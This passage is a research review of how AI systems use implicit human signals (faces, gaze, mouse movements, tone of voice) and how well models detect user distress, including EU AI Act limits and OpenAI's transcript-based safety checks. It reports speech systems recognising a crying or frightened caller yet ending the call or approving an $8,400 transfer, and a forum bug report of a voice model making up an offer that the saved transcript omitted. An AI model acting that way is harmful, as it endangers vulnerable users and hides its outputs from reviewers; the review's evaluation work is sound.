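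The percentages in the table are approximate. Another AI check determined whether a revision had fixed the problem, and on the real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.81 on answers where the researchers had planted errors and so knew what needed fixing. Feedback helped on those answers too, raising the larger model's success rate from 86 to 96 percent and the smaller one's from 43 to 78 percent.

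Don-Yehiya and colleagues also left out about half of the real feedback because it didn't apply to everyone. For example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and only later mentions that it should be vegan. The model needs to know this about the user, even though it isn't a reason to make every pasta recipe vegan.

### Disappointment that users don't mention

A disappointed user may move on to the next question without complaining. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how often disappointment shows in the user's next message. They used 107 English conversations with ChatGPT in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 percent came directly after an answer the user had marked.

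The researchers scored each detector by roughly the share of its alarms that were correct, averaged over strict and lenient settings. Random alarms would score 17.8 percent. The best detectors scored about 33 percent, so most of their alarms would still be false.

The user's reply also added little to what the AI's answer revealed. A small model trained on these conversations scored 33.1 percent when given only the reply, 32.0 percent when given only the answer and 33.0 percent when given both. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, gained more from the reply but scored only 25.9 percent with it.

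Comparing a message with the user's previous one sometimes helped. One user asked for an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop, then replied to the result with only "SHORTER". The sudden change from a full request is more telling than the word by itself. One method that looks for unusual messages improved from 20.0 to 32.8 percent when it also had the previous message.

Saito and colleagues knew which answers had disappointed people only because someone had asked. The collection is small, and better models may find clues that these missed. But some replies probably contain no clue, and recording the user's typing more carefully wouldn't help with those.

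### Learning from faces

People often react to a machine without meaning to communicate with it, for example by scowling at a robot vacuum cleaner. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a computer can learn from such reactions. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid the viewers according to the taxi's score so that they would care how it did, and told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

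Six of the researchers then watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured shapes and tried to rank the three events from best to worst. On average they ordered about 60 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Only the best researcher, who got 78 percent right, did clearly better than chance.

A neural network trained on the viewers' facial movements and nods also ranked the events better than chance in recordings not used in training. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their faces to update its estimate of the rewards as it drove. It earned more than a randomly moving taxi in nine of the ten sessions.

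The experiment shows that faces contain some usable information about whether things are going well. But Cui and colleagues compared their system with chance, not with viewers who pressed a "good" or "bad" button, and they expect deliberate feedback to be more informative in the same amount of time. The viewers had nothing to do but watch, and they had money at stake in each event, whereas someone reading a chatbot's answer may be frowning at something else. Facial expressions are also an unreliable guide to feelings.

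Researchers have also tried using invisible bodily signals. *Playing Games with Implicit Human Feedback*, an earlier study that Cui and colleagues list, used people's biomagnetic signals as feedback. Like the taxi experiment, it involved a task much simpler than judging a page of text.

### Eyes and mouse movements

When people read, they linger over some words and skip others, which text-only feedback doesn't record. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models trained on text and labels alone with the same models given eye movements as well. Adding eye movements raised accuracy from 65.9 to 70.2 percent on one preference dataset and from 54.7 to 62.3 percent on another.

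But nobody had tracked the raters' eyes. A separate model, trained on other people's reading, predicted from the text how long a typical reader would look at each word. If T is the text, g(T) the predicted gaze and Y the rater's preference, then

I(Y; T, g(T)) = I(Y; T),

because anything computed from the text alone can't add information about the rater. The gain is still useful to a developer. It means that the original reward model used the text poorly and that the predicted gaze helped it notice what matters.

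A successor, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also uses predicted gaze rather than data from the raters' own eyes. Readers take in several letters on either side of the point they look at, and more to the right than to the left, so the researchers spread the predicted gaze over neighbouring words. In their best-known comparison, accuracy rose from 68.4 percent with the older method to 74.7 percent.

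Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, did record real behaviour. Their 59 paid online workers asked chatbots about topics of their choice while a webcam estimated where they looked and the website logged their mouse. In 695 comparisons, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked the one they preferred. The researchers then tried to predict the choice:

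| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 55% |
| Text and gaze | 61% |
| Text and mouse | 63% |
| Text, gaze and mouse | 64% |

The best result corresponds to about 0.06 bits per comparison, up from about 0.01 with text alone. Adding gaze data to the mouse data gains only about one and a half points. Mouse movements work well mainly because people have to scroll through long answers and tend to finish reading the ones they like.

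Even these gains may be overstated. The researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. Without that selection, accuracy was 61 percent. Some measurements also include the time workers spent marking their choice, so they may partly reflect the act of answering.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences. An AI judge scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after training. Training on predictions from text and mouse data raised the score by 0.35 points on average. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, apparently because webcam tracking is noisy. The gain was 0.12 with predictions from text alone and 0.11 with the workers' actual choices.

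Surprisingly, guesses about people's preferences worked better than the preferences themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the confidence level attached to each prediction, which let training give more weight to the clear cases, while the workers' choices all counted equally. The workers had also rated the answers on a five-point scale. Those ratings, which the researchers did not use here, might have supplied some of the missing information about confidence without a camera or a mouse log.

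When people compare images, their eye movements may reveal doubt as well as preference, according to *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026). A rater could also say how sure they are, and nobody seems to have tested whether gaze adds anything to that answer.

### Privacy and the European ban

Real reactions take a lot of work to collect. Chang and colleagues discarded data from 24 of their original 83 workers after quality checks. Their method also requires people to read new answers in every round of training, which an ordinary reward model does not.

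Recording people's reactions also exposes them in ways that collecting labels doesn't. Cui and colleagues warn that a company could watch people's faces during advertisements or political messages to infer their beliefs and make the messages more persuasive. People who know that a system adapts to their expressions could fake those expressions to manipulate it.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans selling, deploying or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, according to Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines*. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines on it two days later, according to Marassi (2025), in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

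The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour. This includes facial expressions, voice patterns and the way someone types, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, but not the content of written text, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains. An employer may therefore use AI to find signs of frustration in the wording of an employee's message, but not in their typing rhythm.

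The ban very probably covers a system that infers annoyance from the faces or voices of paid raters in the EU, because they are at work. Freelancers who rate answers at home are a less certain case, but the ban also covers recruitment and probation, which suggests that the Commission reads "workplace" broadly. The exception for medical or safety reasons clearly doesn't cover training a more likeable chatbot.

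A system that infers only which answer a rater prefers is harder to classify. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that the guidelines allow noting that someone is smiling, but treat concluding that the person is happy as emotion recognition. Cui and colleagues' network converted facial movements to points without naming an emotion. A developer could argue that preferring answer A isn't an emotion, but a regulator might reply that the system works only because it detects pleasure and annoyance.

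The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mostly does not cover ordinary users. For example, CMS says it allows a call centre to track its customers' emotions with voice recognition, though other rules may still apply. That changes when an employer provides the chatbot to its employees. The exception for medical reasons would help little there, because the Commission reads it narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

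## Do models that take in speech use the tone of voice?

A voice assistant already receives its users' voices, so it could respond to their tone without extra recording. In tests, though, most speech models rely mainly on the words. Several can identify that a caller is crying or frightened when asked directly, but still respond as if they had only a transcript. OpenAI's safety checks on voice conversations have also relied at least partly on transcripts.

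### Two ways to build a voice assistant

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a chain of three models. The first transcribed the user's speech, the second answered the text and the third read the answer aloud. Transcription removed the user's tone of voice, so the model that wrote the answer never received it.

Transcripts lose other sounds along with tone of voice. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) ran simulated phone calls through a similar chain. The transcripts left out 35 of 36 second voices, such as someone telling the caller what to say, and 11 of 13 background sounds.

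In a speech model, an audio encoder turns the recording into a series of numbers. A language model receives these numbers along with any written instructions and replies in text or sound. The numbers can preserve the tone of voice, but the encoder may drop much of the vocal detail, and the language model may give little weight to the rest.

Some products combine the two designs. GPT-Live, which now runs ChatGPT Voice, processes sound continuously but sends harder questions to another model in the background. OpenAI does not specify whether that model receives the sound. If it receives only text, the prosody is lost and the model answers the harder questions from the words alone.

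### Neutral words in an emotional voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, October 2025) introduced LISTEN, a set of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about what a speaker feels. The audio clips come from existing collections. In some, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in various emotional tones. In others, the words and voice agree, or they conflict, as in the sarcastic sitcom lines of MUStARD++. The last group has only nonverbal sounds such as laughs and sighs.

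The researchers tested five speech models (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Baichuan-Omni-1.5) and one text model. The speech models received the transcript, the recording or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average. The table gives the percentage of its answers that were correct, and the percentage someone would get on the recordings by always choosing the most common emotion:

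| | Text | Audio | Both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 96.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 16.9 |
| Words and voice agree | 38.8 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 26.5 |
| Words and voice conflict | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| No words | | 15.7 | | 32.6 |

The model's 96.6 percent accuracy is also how often it answered "neutral", because that was always the correct answer for a neutral transcript. The other speech models answered "neutral" 81 to 85 percent of the time. This is reasonable when a model has only a plain sentence to read, but the models still answered "neutral" too often when they also heard an emotional voice.

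Qwen2.5-Omni shows most clearly how words can reduce a model's use of tone of voice. It identified the emotion behind neutrally worded sentences 34.0 percent of the time from the recording alone, but only 19.8 percent of the time when it also had the transcript, even though the transcript only repeated words from the recording.

When words and voice conflicted, Gemini often answered "ridicule" or "frustration". Chen, Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that models detect the conflict but can't identify the emotion behind it. The evidence that models detect even the conflict is weak, since 42.6 percent is barely above the score for always choosing the most common emotion. The rise from 31.8 with the transcript to 36.9 with the recording doesn't show that the voice helped either, because the correct answer also changed, from the emotion the words expressed to the one the speaker implied.

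### Happy words in a sad voice

In *DEAF*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic speech to create sharper conflicts between words and tone. They generated each of 104 sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad tones, then asked seven speech models to describe the emotional tone of the voice. When words and tone clashed, the best model, Audio Flamingo 3, named the right tone 14.6 percent of the time, and the audio version of GPT-4o 0.4 percent. Random guessing among the four emotions would be right 25 percent of the time, so uncertainty alone does not explain the errors. In a separate breakdown of GPT-4o's answers, 65 percent matched the emotion in the words. That share rose to 99.7 percent when the researchers added a written hint that agreed with the words.

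People identified the tone in only 52 percent of a sample of 100 clips. Some of the synthetic voices were probably unconvincing, but the models still did far worse than people.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the tone but don't trust it, but their evidence doesn't show this. They found that whether a model's answer was marked correct usually changed between a clip whose tone matched the words and one whose tone didn't. The same change would occur with a model that ignored the voice and answered "happy" both times, because it would be right about the first clip and wrong about the second.

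### Recognising distress and ignoring it

*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) provides better evidence for the same conclusion. It reports tests of four commercial systems in simulated phone calls: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni, and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI describes GPT-Realtime-2 as its first voice model with GPT-5-level reasoning (*Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026).

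In one scenario, the system plays an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call. The caller insists that nothing is wrong, but is crying. Each of the four systems ended the call as routine in all five of its runs. The systems also approved an $8,400 bank transfer for a customer who sounded frightened in 19 of 20 runs, and signed up a person who volunteered sarcastically in all 20.

The researchers played the callers' opening words again and asked the systems directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four systems reliably said yes, and said so less often when the same words came in a calm or sincere voice. A text model given only the words never judged the speaker distressed or frightened in 20 attempts at each question. So the three systems must have picked up these feelings from the voice, but they didn't use them when deciding what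 to do.

Three scripts with five runs each are too few to show how common this is. Mangla's test, run in September 2026, is much larger, covering 183 scenarios and 28 speech systems from 11 companies. Each scenario keeps the caller's words fixed and changes the sound so that a different action becomes correct. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The supplier's rules require a hold on the disconnection in that case. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked about the sound, but three of them scheduled the disconnection anyway.

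To find out whether a system uses the sound at all, Mangla compared its score on the recordings with its score on exact transcripts. A transcription chain took the same test, because its score can also change a little when transcription errors creep in. The measure is

(system on audio − system on transcript) − (chain on audio − chain on transcript).

A system that ignores the voice should score about zero on this test. Of the 23 systems that could take it, 11 scored reliably above zero. Those 11 included only one of the seven commercial live voice agents and neither of OpenAI's two systems.

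On calls where the sound mattered, the median system scored 0.34 out of 1, the same as the chain, and the best scored 0.57. About 20 volunteers scored 0.61 on the calls they answered. This comparison is loose because the volunteers knew that the voice mattered, while the systems often had a written rule that the volunteers didn't see. Newer models were not reliably better at acting on sound than older ones from the same family.

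The leading systems responded much better to obvious alarm than to quieter feelings. When they had correctly identified panic, gasping, grief or a whispered call for help, they still carried out the spoken request in 6 percent of cases. The figure was 52 percent for confusion, resignation, slurred speech, sarcasm or tears over a debt. Volunteers showed a similar but smaller difference, so some of the quieter calls may have been harder to judge. However, a person trying to hide distress is more likely to sound resigned than panicked.

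Mangla estimates that perfect recognition of sounds would raise the leading systems' scores by 0.04, while perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. The choice of clips may exaggerate this difference. A Gemini model selected most of them without any human check, which favours sounds that models can recognise. On 39 clips that people had checked, most of which the Gemini model had rejected, the leading systems recognised the sound about half as well as the volunteers did (0.35 against 0.75). Nearly all the clips also used the same synthetic voice. Models probably miss a good deal in real voices, as well as failing to act on what they recognise.

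### Why words win

Developers build most speech models by training text models on speech paired with text. Chen, Guo and colleagues suspect that the models keep their original preference for words. Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, found a preference for text that goes beyond tone. Even when explicitly told to trust the audio, speech models follow a written text that conflicts with a recording far more often than they follow one that conflicts with another written text.

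Training on transcription may also teach a model to discard tone. The correct transcript of "I'm fine" is the same whether the speaker sounds cheerful or strained, so the training does not reward the model for distinguishing them. Bartelds and colleagues cite research in which audio encoders lost much of the vocal detail in their later stages, and the language model did not use the detail that remained.

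The labels can cause the same problem. Suppose a developer works out the desired response Y from the transcript T alone. Then, for any prosody P,

I(Y;P|T) = 0,

because once the words are known, tone can't help to predict a response that someone derived from the words. A model trained only on such examples has no reason to use the voice. Tests made this way have the same blind spot. For GPT-4o, OpenAI converted existing written tests into synthetic speech, so a model could pass them without using tone.

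These explanations are compatible, and the experiments on finished models can't show how much each contributes.

### Attempts to correct it

Bartelds and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to tell the four systems to pay attention to how the caller sounded and not to act on the words alone if the voice signalled distress, coercion or insincerity. The systems then referred the frightened customer's transfer to staff in 15 of 20 runs, and each still approved the calm customer's transfer in four of five runs. They also mentioned the crying caller's distress more often, but kept the line open for that caller in only 1 of 20 runs.

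More specific help works better. Mangla gave Gemini 3.7 Flash a written description of the caller's voice and a written rule for each call, such as what to do if the caller sounds confused. On emotional calls that originally had no rule, its score rose from 0.40 to 0.83. A text model given an exact transcript and the voice description, but no audio, scored 0.76 across all the calls where sound mattered, higher than any speech system scored without help.

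These gains are upper limits, because the descriptions came from the instructions used to create the voices, which wouldn't exist for real callers. When Gemini had to write its own description of the voice before acting, its score rose by only 0.03. It tended to understate the feeling, for example calling a sobbing caller "stressed and weary". In 22 of 30 cases where its note understated or mislabelled the feeling, the same model had chosen the right description from a list. A developer who wants notes on a caller's voice may therefore do better to ask a model specific questions than to ask for a free description.

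Other researchers have changed the models themselves. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) presents TextPro-SLM, which gives a text model a numerical summary of the speaker's prosody along with the words. After training on roughly 1,000 hours of audio, it did better than all the models its developers compared it with on four tests of understanding vocal cues. Adding more of these summaries helped only slightly. The tests measure whether a model recognises a cue, not whether it would act on one.

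### What OpenAI's safety checks use

In 2024, OpenAI's automatic checks on voice conversations worked mostly from text, although GPT‑4o processed sound. According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI transcribed both the user's speech and the model's, and ran its existing text moderation system on the transcripts. In its safety tests, OpenAI also scored only the words of the model's replies, unless the test was about the sound itself.

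The main exception was a separate classifier that checked the sound of the model's voice and stopped the output if it differed from the approved voices. OpenAI acknowledged that tests with synthetic speech might not capture differences in users' intonation, background noise or people talking over each other.

OpenAI does not make clear whether the live checks on GPT-Live, released in July 2026, use sound. These checks can redirect the model, play a safety message or end the call. OpenAI also applies the same monitoring and review systems that it uses for its text models, which suggests that it still relies heavily on transcripts. But its human testers examined some risks that depend on sound, such as those involving users with childlike voices.

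The new automatic tests mainly cover dangerous words. For one set, OpenAI generated prompts from its written safety policies and converted them to speech. GPT-Live-1 scored 0.98 on self-harm, compared with 0.72 for its predecessor. This is good evidence that the model responds properly when someone says something alarming out loud, but little evidence of how it responds to a caller who says "I'm fine" while crying, because the test prompts expressed the danger in words.

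### What a reviewer of transcripts misses

A reviewer who has only the transcript can't tell whether a user was whispering, slurring their words or close to tears, or whether someone who sounded like a child was using an adult's account. The reviewer also can't tell whether another person in the room was telling the user what to say, unless the transcript includes that person's words. More than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, including those who only dictate, so even rare cases could affect many people.

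Transcripts also leave out how the model sounds. The same reassuring sentence can sound kind, bored or seductive. During tests of GPT-4o, the model once shouted "No!" and then carried on in a voice similar to the tester's. A transcript would have kept the words but not the change in voice.

A transcript may even omit some of the model's words. *Bug Report*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a test in which GPT-Realtime-2 was supposed to explain protection plans for electronic devices. It listed the plans correctly, then offered to cancel a subscription and made up an expiry date. The saved transcript stopped at the word "I", just before the offer, so a reviewer reading only that transcript would have seen an ordinary answer that broke off. The user who posted the report saw this two or three times in about two weeks of testing, but one report can't show how common the fault is.

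The speech models that researchers have tested are unreliable judges of tone of voice, which limits their use for reviewing recordings. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) tested models and people on 189 sentences, each spoken with two different emotions and with a suitable reply written for each version. A judge heard one version and chose between the two replies. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 11 models, was right 65 percent of the time even when the prompt told it to focus on emotion and prosody, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Human judges ranged from 62 to 100 percent.

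The same model was right 91 percent of the time when it received both recordings and had to match them to the replies. It could evidently detect the difference in tone, but often failed to use it when given only one recording. In longer conversations, where the right reply depended on when the user had become frustrated, it scored 52 percent with one recording, while people scored 88 to 92 percent.

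A safety reviewer normally has only one recording of what the user said. A developer could have a synthesiser read the same words in a neutral voice, then ask the judge to compare the two recordings. Miller and colleagues did not test this, but their results give some reason to think it would help.

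## How well can a model judge a user's wellbeing from a conversation?

Chatbots usually respond well when a user says plainly that they are thinking about suicide. They are less reliable when the signs are indirect or come up one at a time, even if every sign is in the text. A recording of the user's voice wouldn't help a model connect signs spread across several typed messages, so developers probably have more to gain at first from improving how models interpret text than from adding other channels such as audio.

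### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe worrying conversations and the responses it wants from ChatGPT. It trains the model with these guides and then scores the model's responses against them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how common such conversations are, along with scores for the October 2025 version of GPT-5 and the version before it:

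| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Score, October 2025 | Score, earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 91% | 77% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 92% | 27% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 97% | 50% |

The 0.15 percent figure for suicide includes only users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible planning or intent, so it leaves out users who only hint at either.

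In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, 91 percent of ChatGPT's responses followed OpenAI's guides. That score isn't the share of suicidal users that ChatGPT recognised. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the model should do better in ordinary use. The GPT-5.1 system card describes OpenAI's tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that include bad responses from older models. But a developer can only pick conversations in which it has already recognised the distress, so we can probably learn little from these tests about users whose distress nobody noticed.

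OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, but agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 percent of judgements. If we assume, as with the preference labels, that each judgement has one right answer and that clinicians make mistakes independently, each clinician would be right 82 to 87 percent of the time. The model's scores are higher because they measure agreement with OpenAI's written guides, which are more consistent than a group of clinicians.

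Some of the disagreement is about what good care is. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some prioritised safety and others prioritised engagement or cultural context. Researchers have also read the same figure in opposite ways. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one model invited users who disclosed a risk of suicide to keep talking in only 14 percent of its replies, and warned that withdrawing from these users could stigmatise them. Peart and colleagues cite the 14 percent as a sign that models still encourage such users to keep chatting.

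Anthropic runs a classifier that scans conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it finds any, a banner appears with links to helplines. The classifier also flags fiction about suicide, but an unneeded banner does little harm.

Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports how often its models responded appropriately in three tests:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
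|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| A conversation of several messages | 86% | 56% |
| A real conversation that had already gone badly | 91% | 36% |

The two models perform almost the same on single messages but very differently in longer conversations. A developer who reported only the single-message results would have made the older model look almost as safe as the newer one.

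Newer models haven't always done better. In 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely fixed them by changing the Claude.ai system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that included user wellbeing.

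### Five remarks in passing

People often mention their troubles while asking for help with something else. Peart and colleagues tested whether models connect such remarks. They worked with three mental health support workers in London to write a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday matters, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, at three levels of seriousness. The signs of depression included a poor appetite, avoiding friends and "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

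In half of the comparison, all five signs came in the last message. In the other half, one sign came in every fifth message, ending with the last. Two of the support workers decided how strong the model's final reply should be in each case, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside and dealing with the user's safety first. They expected almost the same response whether the signs came together or spread out. The table gives the percentage of final replies that met their standard, and the percentage that suggested any support at all:

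| | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Any support, signs together | Any support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | 87 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68 | 59 | 100 | 91 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 3 | 100 | 71 |
| Grok 4.3 | 41 | 3 | 96 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39 | 6 | 100 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26 | 4 | 94 | 57 |

Despite its drop from 59 to 3 percent, GPT-5.5 usually detected some sign of distress, since it still suggested support in 71 percent of the conversations with scattered signs. It seems to have responded to the last remark and given too little weight to the four before it. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether; 57 percent of its replies didn't acknowledge it.

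Peart and colleagues graded only the final reply. A model that had suggested seeing a doctor after the second and third remarks got no credit for it, though those earlier suggestions may have been a good reason not to repeat the advice. They also tested the models without the system prompts, extra reasoning or separate safety systems that ChatGPT and Claude.ai use, so those products may do better. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured Claude, but one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing how the signs had been presented and agreed closely with it.

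A more serious gap is that the test had no conversations in which a user makes a few mild remarks but is fine. A model could score well by treating every mention of a late night as a warning sign. Without such conversations in the test, Claude's lead may reflect either better judgement or just a greater tendency to intervene.

Models also handled indirect signs less well in other tests. Peart and colleagues cite work by Tong Li's team in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1 percent of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts, but only 51.9 percent of implicit ones. *SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested more than 40 language models on Chinese group chats. It found that the models judged suicide risk less well without the surrounding dialogue, and that signs of high risk emerged only after several messages.

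### Recognising a crisis and responding to it

A model can recognise a crisis and still respond badly. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) contains 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with the user's side written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation has a checklist of requirements, such as recognising the distress, calming the user and naming a suitable crisis service. The best of 25 models met 88.4 percent of the requirements, weighted by importance, and the median model met 71.4 percent.

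In 35.3 percent of the conversations where models met every requirement for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one step towards getting help. The missing step was often a detail. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the models offered some route to human help in 94.5 percent of them. The models' replies did not improve as the danger became more urgent.

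The checklists may reward thoroughness more than good judgement, since longer replies tended to score higher. Clinicians also agreed least on recognition, giving the same verdict on 75.1 percent of the requirements. They agreed slightly more often when the user's distress was implicit, so subtle distress doesn't explain the disagreement. Rein and colleagues think the clinicians differed over whether a reply has to name the danger or can show recognition through its advice.

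*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) found that telling eight models a user was suicidal made them engage more with the user, but didn't reliably make their responses safer. So even a perfect detector of distress, whether it used text or voice, wouldn't by itself ensure safe responses.

A filter can also respond to the wrong sign of distress. One model in Rein and colleagues' test returned nothing in 34.2 percent of conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8 percent of those about planning suicide.

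### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. The share of users at risk is called the base rate. Suppose it is 0.15 percent, as in OpenAI's estimate for suicide, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the users at risk and 1 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
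|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12 percent of the flags (1,350 of 11,335) are right. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The detector's accuracy figures are invented, and the share of its flags that are right depends mostly on its false alarm rate. If it flagged 0.1 percent of users not at risk instead of 1 percent, 57 percent of its flags would be right. If it caught every user at risk but still flagged 1 percent of the others, only 13 percent would be right.

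Now suppose the users are speaking, and 40 percent of those at risk sound strained, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. A strained voice then doubles the odds that someone is at risk. Among the flagged users, 540 of those at risk and 1,997 of the others would sound strained, so about 21 percent of flagged users with strained voices would be at risk.

A strained voice could help a developer decide which flagged users to check first. But 810 of the 1,350 flagged users at risk don't sound strained, so a developer who checked only those who do would miss most of the at-risk users identified from text. Voice would also do little to help find the 150 at-risk users who weren't flagged. About one in 6,600 unflagged users is at risk, and this rises only to one in 3,300 among those who sound strained.

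The 21 percent figure also assumes that the two cues are independent, meaning that among people at risk, and likewise among people who aren't, those flagged for their words are no more likely than others to sound strained. This assumption rarely holds. Many falsely flagged users will be miserable but not suicidal, perhaps after a breakup, and misery affects both what they say and how they sound. If 35 percent of falsely flagged users sounded strained, instead of 20 percent, counting only the flagged users who sound strained would raise the share of correct flags from 12 percent to only 13 percent.

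Many speech models infer a speaker's tone from the words, which can increase the overlap between their output and the text. If a model labels someone's voice as sad because they said something sad, a developer who adds that label to the text counts the same evidence twice.

### Does talking to a chatbot affect people differently from typing?

Voice could affect users' wellbeing even if it were useless for detecting distress. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, studied its effect in the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial that Phang and colleagues also analysed. They randomly assigned participants to type to ChatGPT, talk to a version with a neutral voice, or talk to one with a more expressive voice. All participants were supposed to use their assigned version for at least five minutes a day.

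For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences were about 0.03 to 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 points on a 1-to-5 dependence scale. The advantage shrank with heavier use. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use than those who typed.

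Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to use it. Heavy users were lonelier at the end, which could mean that long sessions made them lonely or that people who were becoming lonely talked to the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than using none. The voice versions had different instructions about how to behave, so sound wasn't the only difference between the groups.

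None of this shows whether a recording helps to detect distress, but the trial found that when people typed, they disclosed more about themselves and more often shared problems and sought support. Phang and colleagues found the opposite on the ordinary ChatGPT platform, but users there chose whether to speak.

The two results aren't fully comparable because Fang and colleagues counted emotional cues per message, while the platform study counted them per conversation. Nearly 70 percent of the participants had also never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and some may have felt awkward talking to it. Still, the trial suggests that a developer who moves users from typing to speech could gain tone of voice but lose some disclosures.

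### Adding the user's face to a typed chat

Researchers have also tried giving a chatbot information about the user's face. *Empathic Prompting* (Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a camera films the user and commercial software estimates which emotion the face shows, how strong that emotion is, and how pleasant and excited the face looks. The system averages these estimates over three seconds and adds them to the text that the language model receives, so the model needs no new training.

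Under the instructions, if a user's words and facial expression disagree, the model should respond to the words first and then ask about the difference. For a user who describes a calm day with a sad expression, the suggested reply is to mention "a veil of melancholy" and ask whether something else is on their mind. Asking is sensible because the expression is weak evidence, and the user can explain that they were only concentrating.

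Stacchio and colleagues tested the system on five members of their own laboratory, who looked at emotional pictures and then chatted with it about them for five minutes. The participants generally found the chatbot friendly and intelligent, but gave low ratings when asked whether they felt relaxed rather than anxious. The study didn't test a version without the camera, so it can't show that facial information improved anything.

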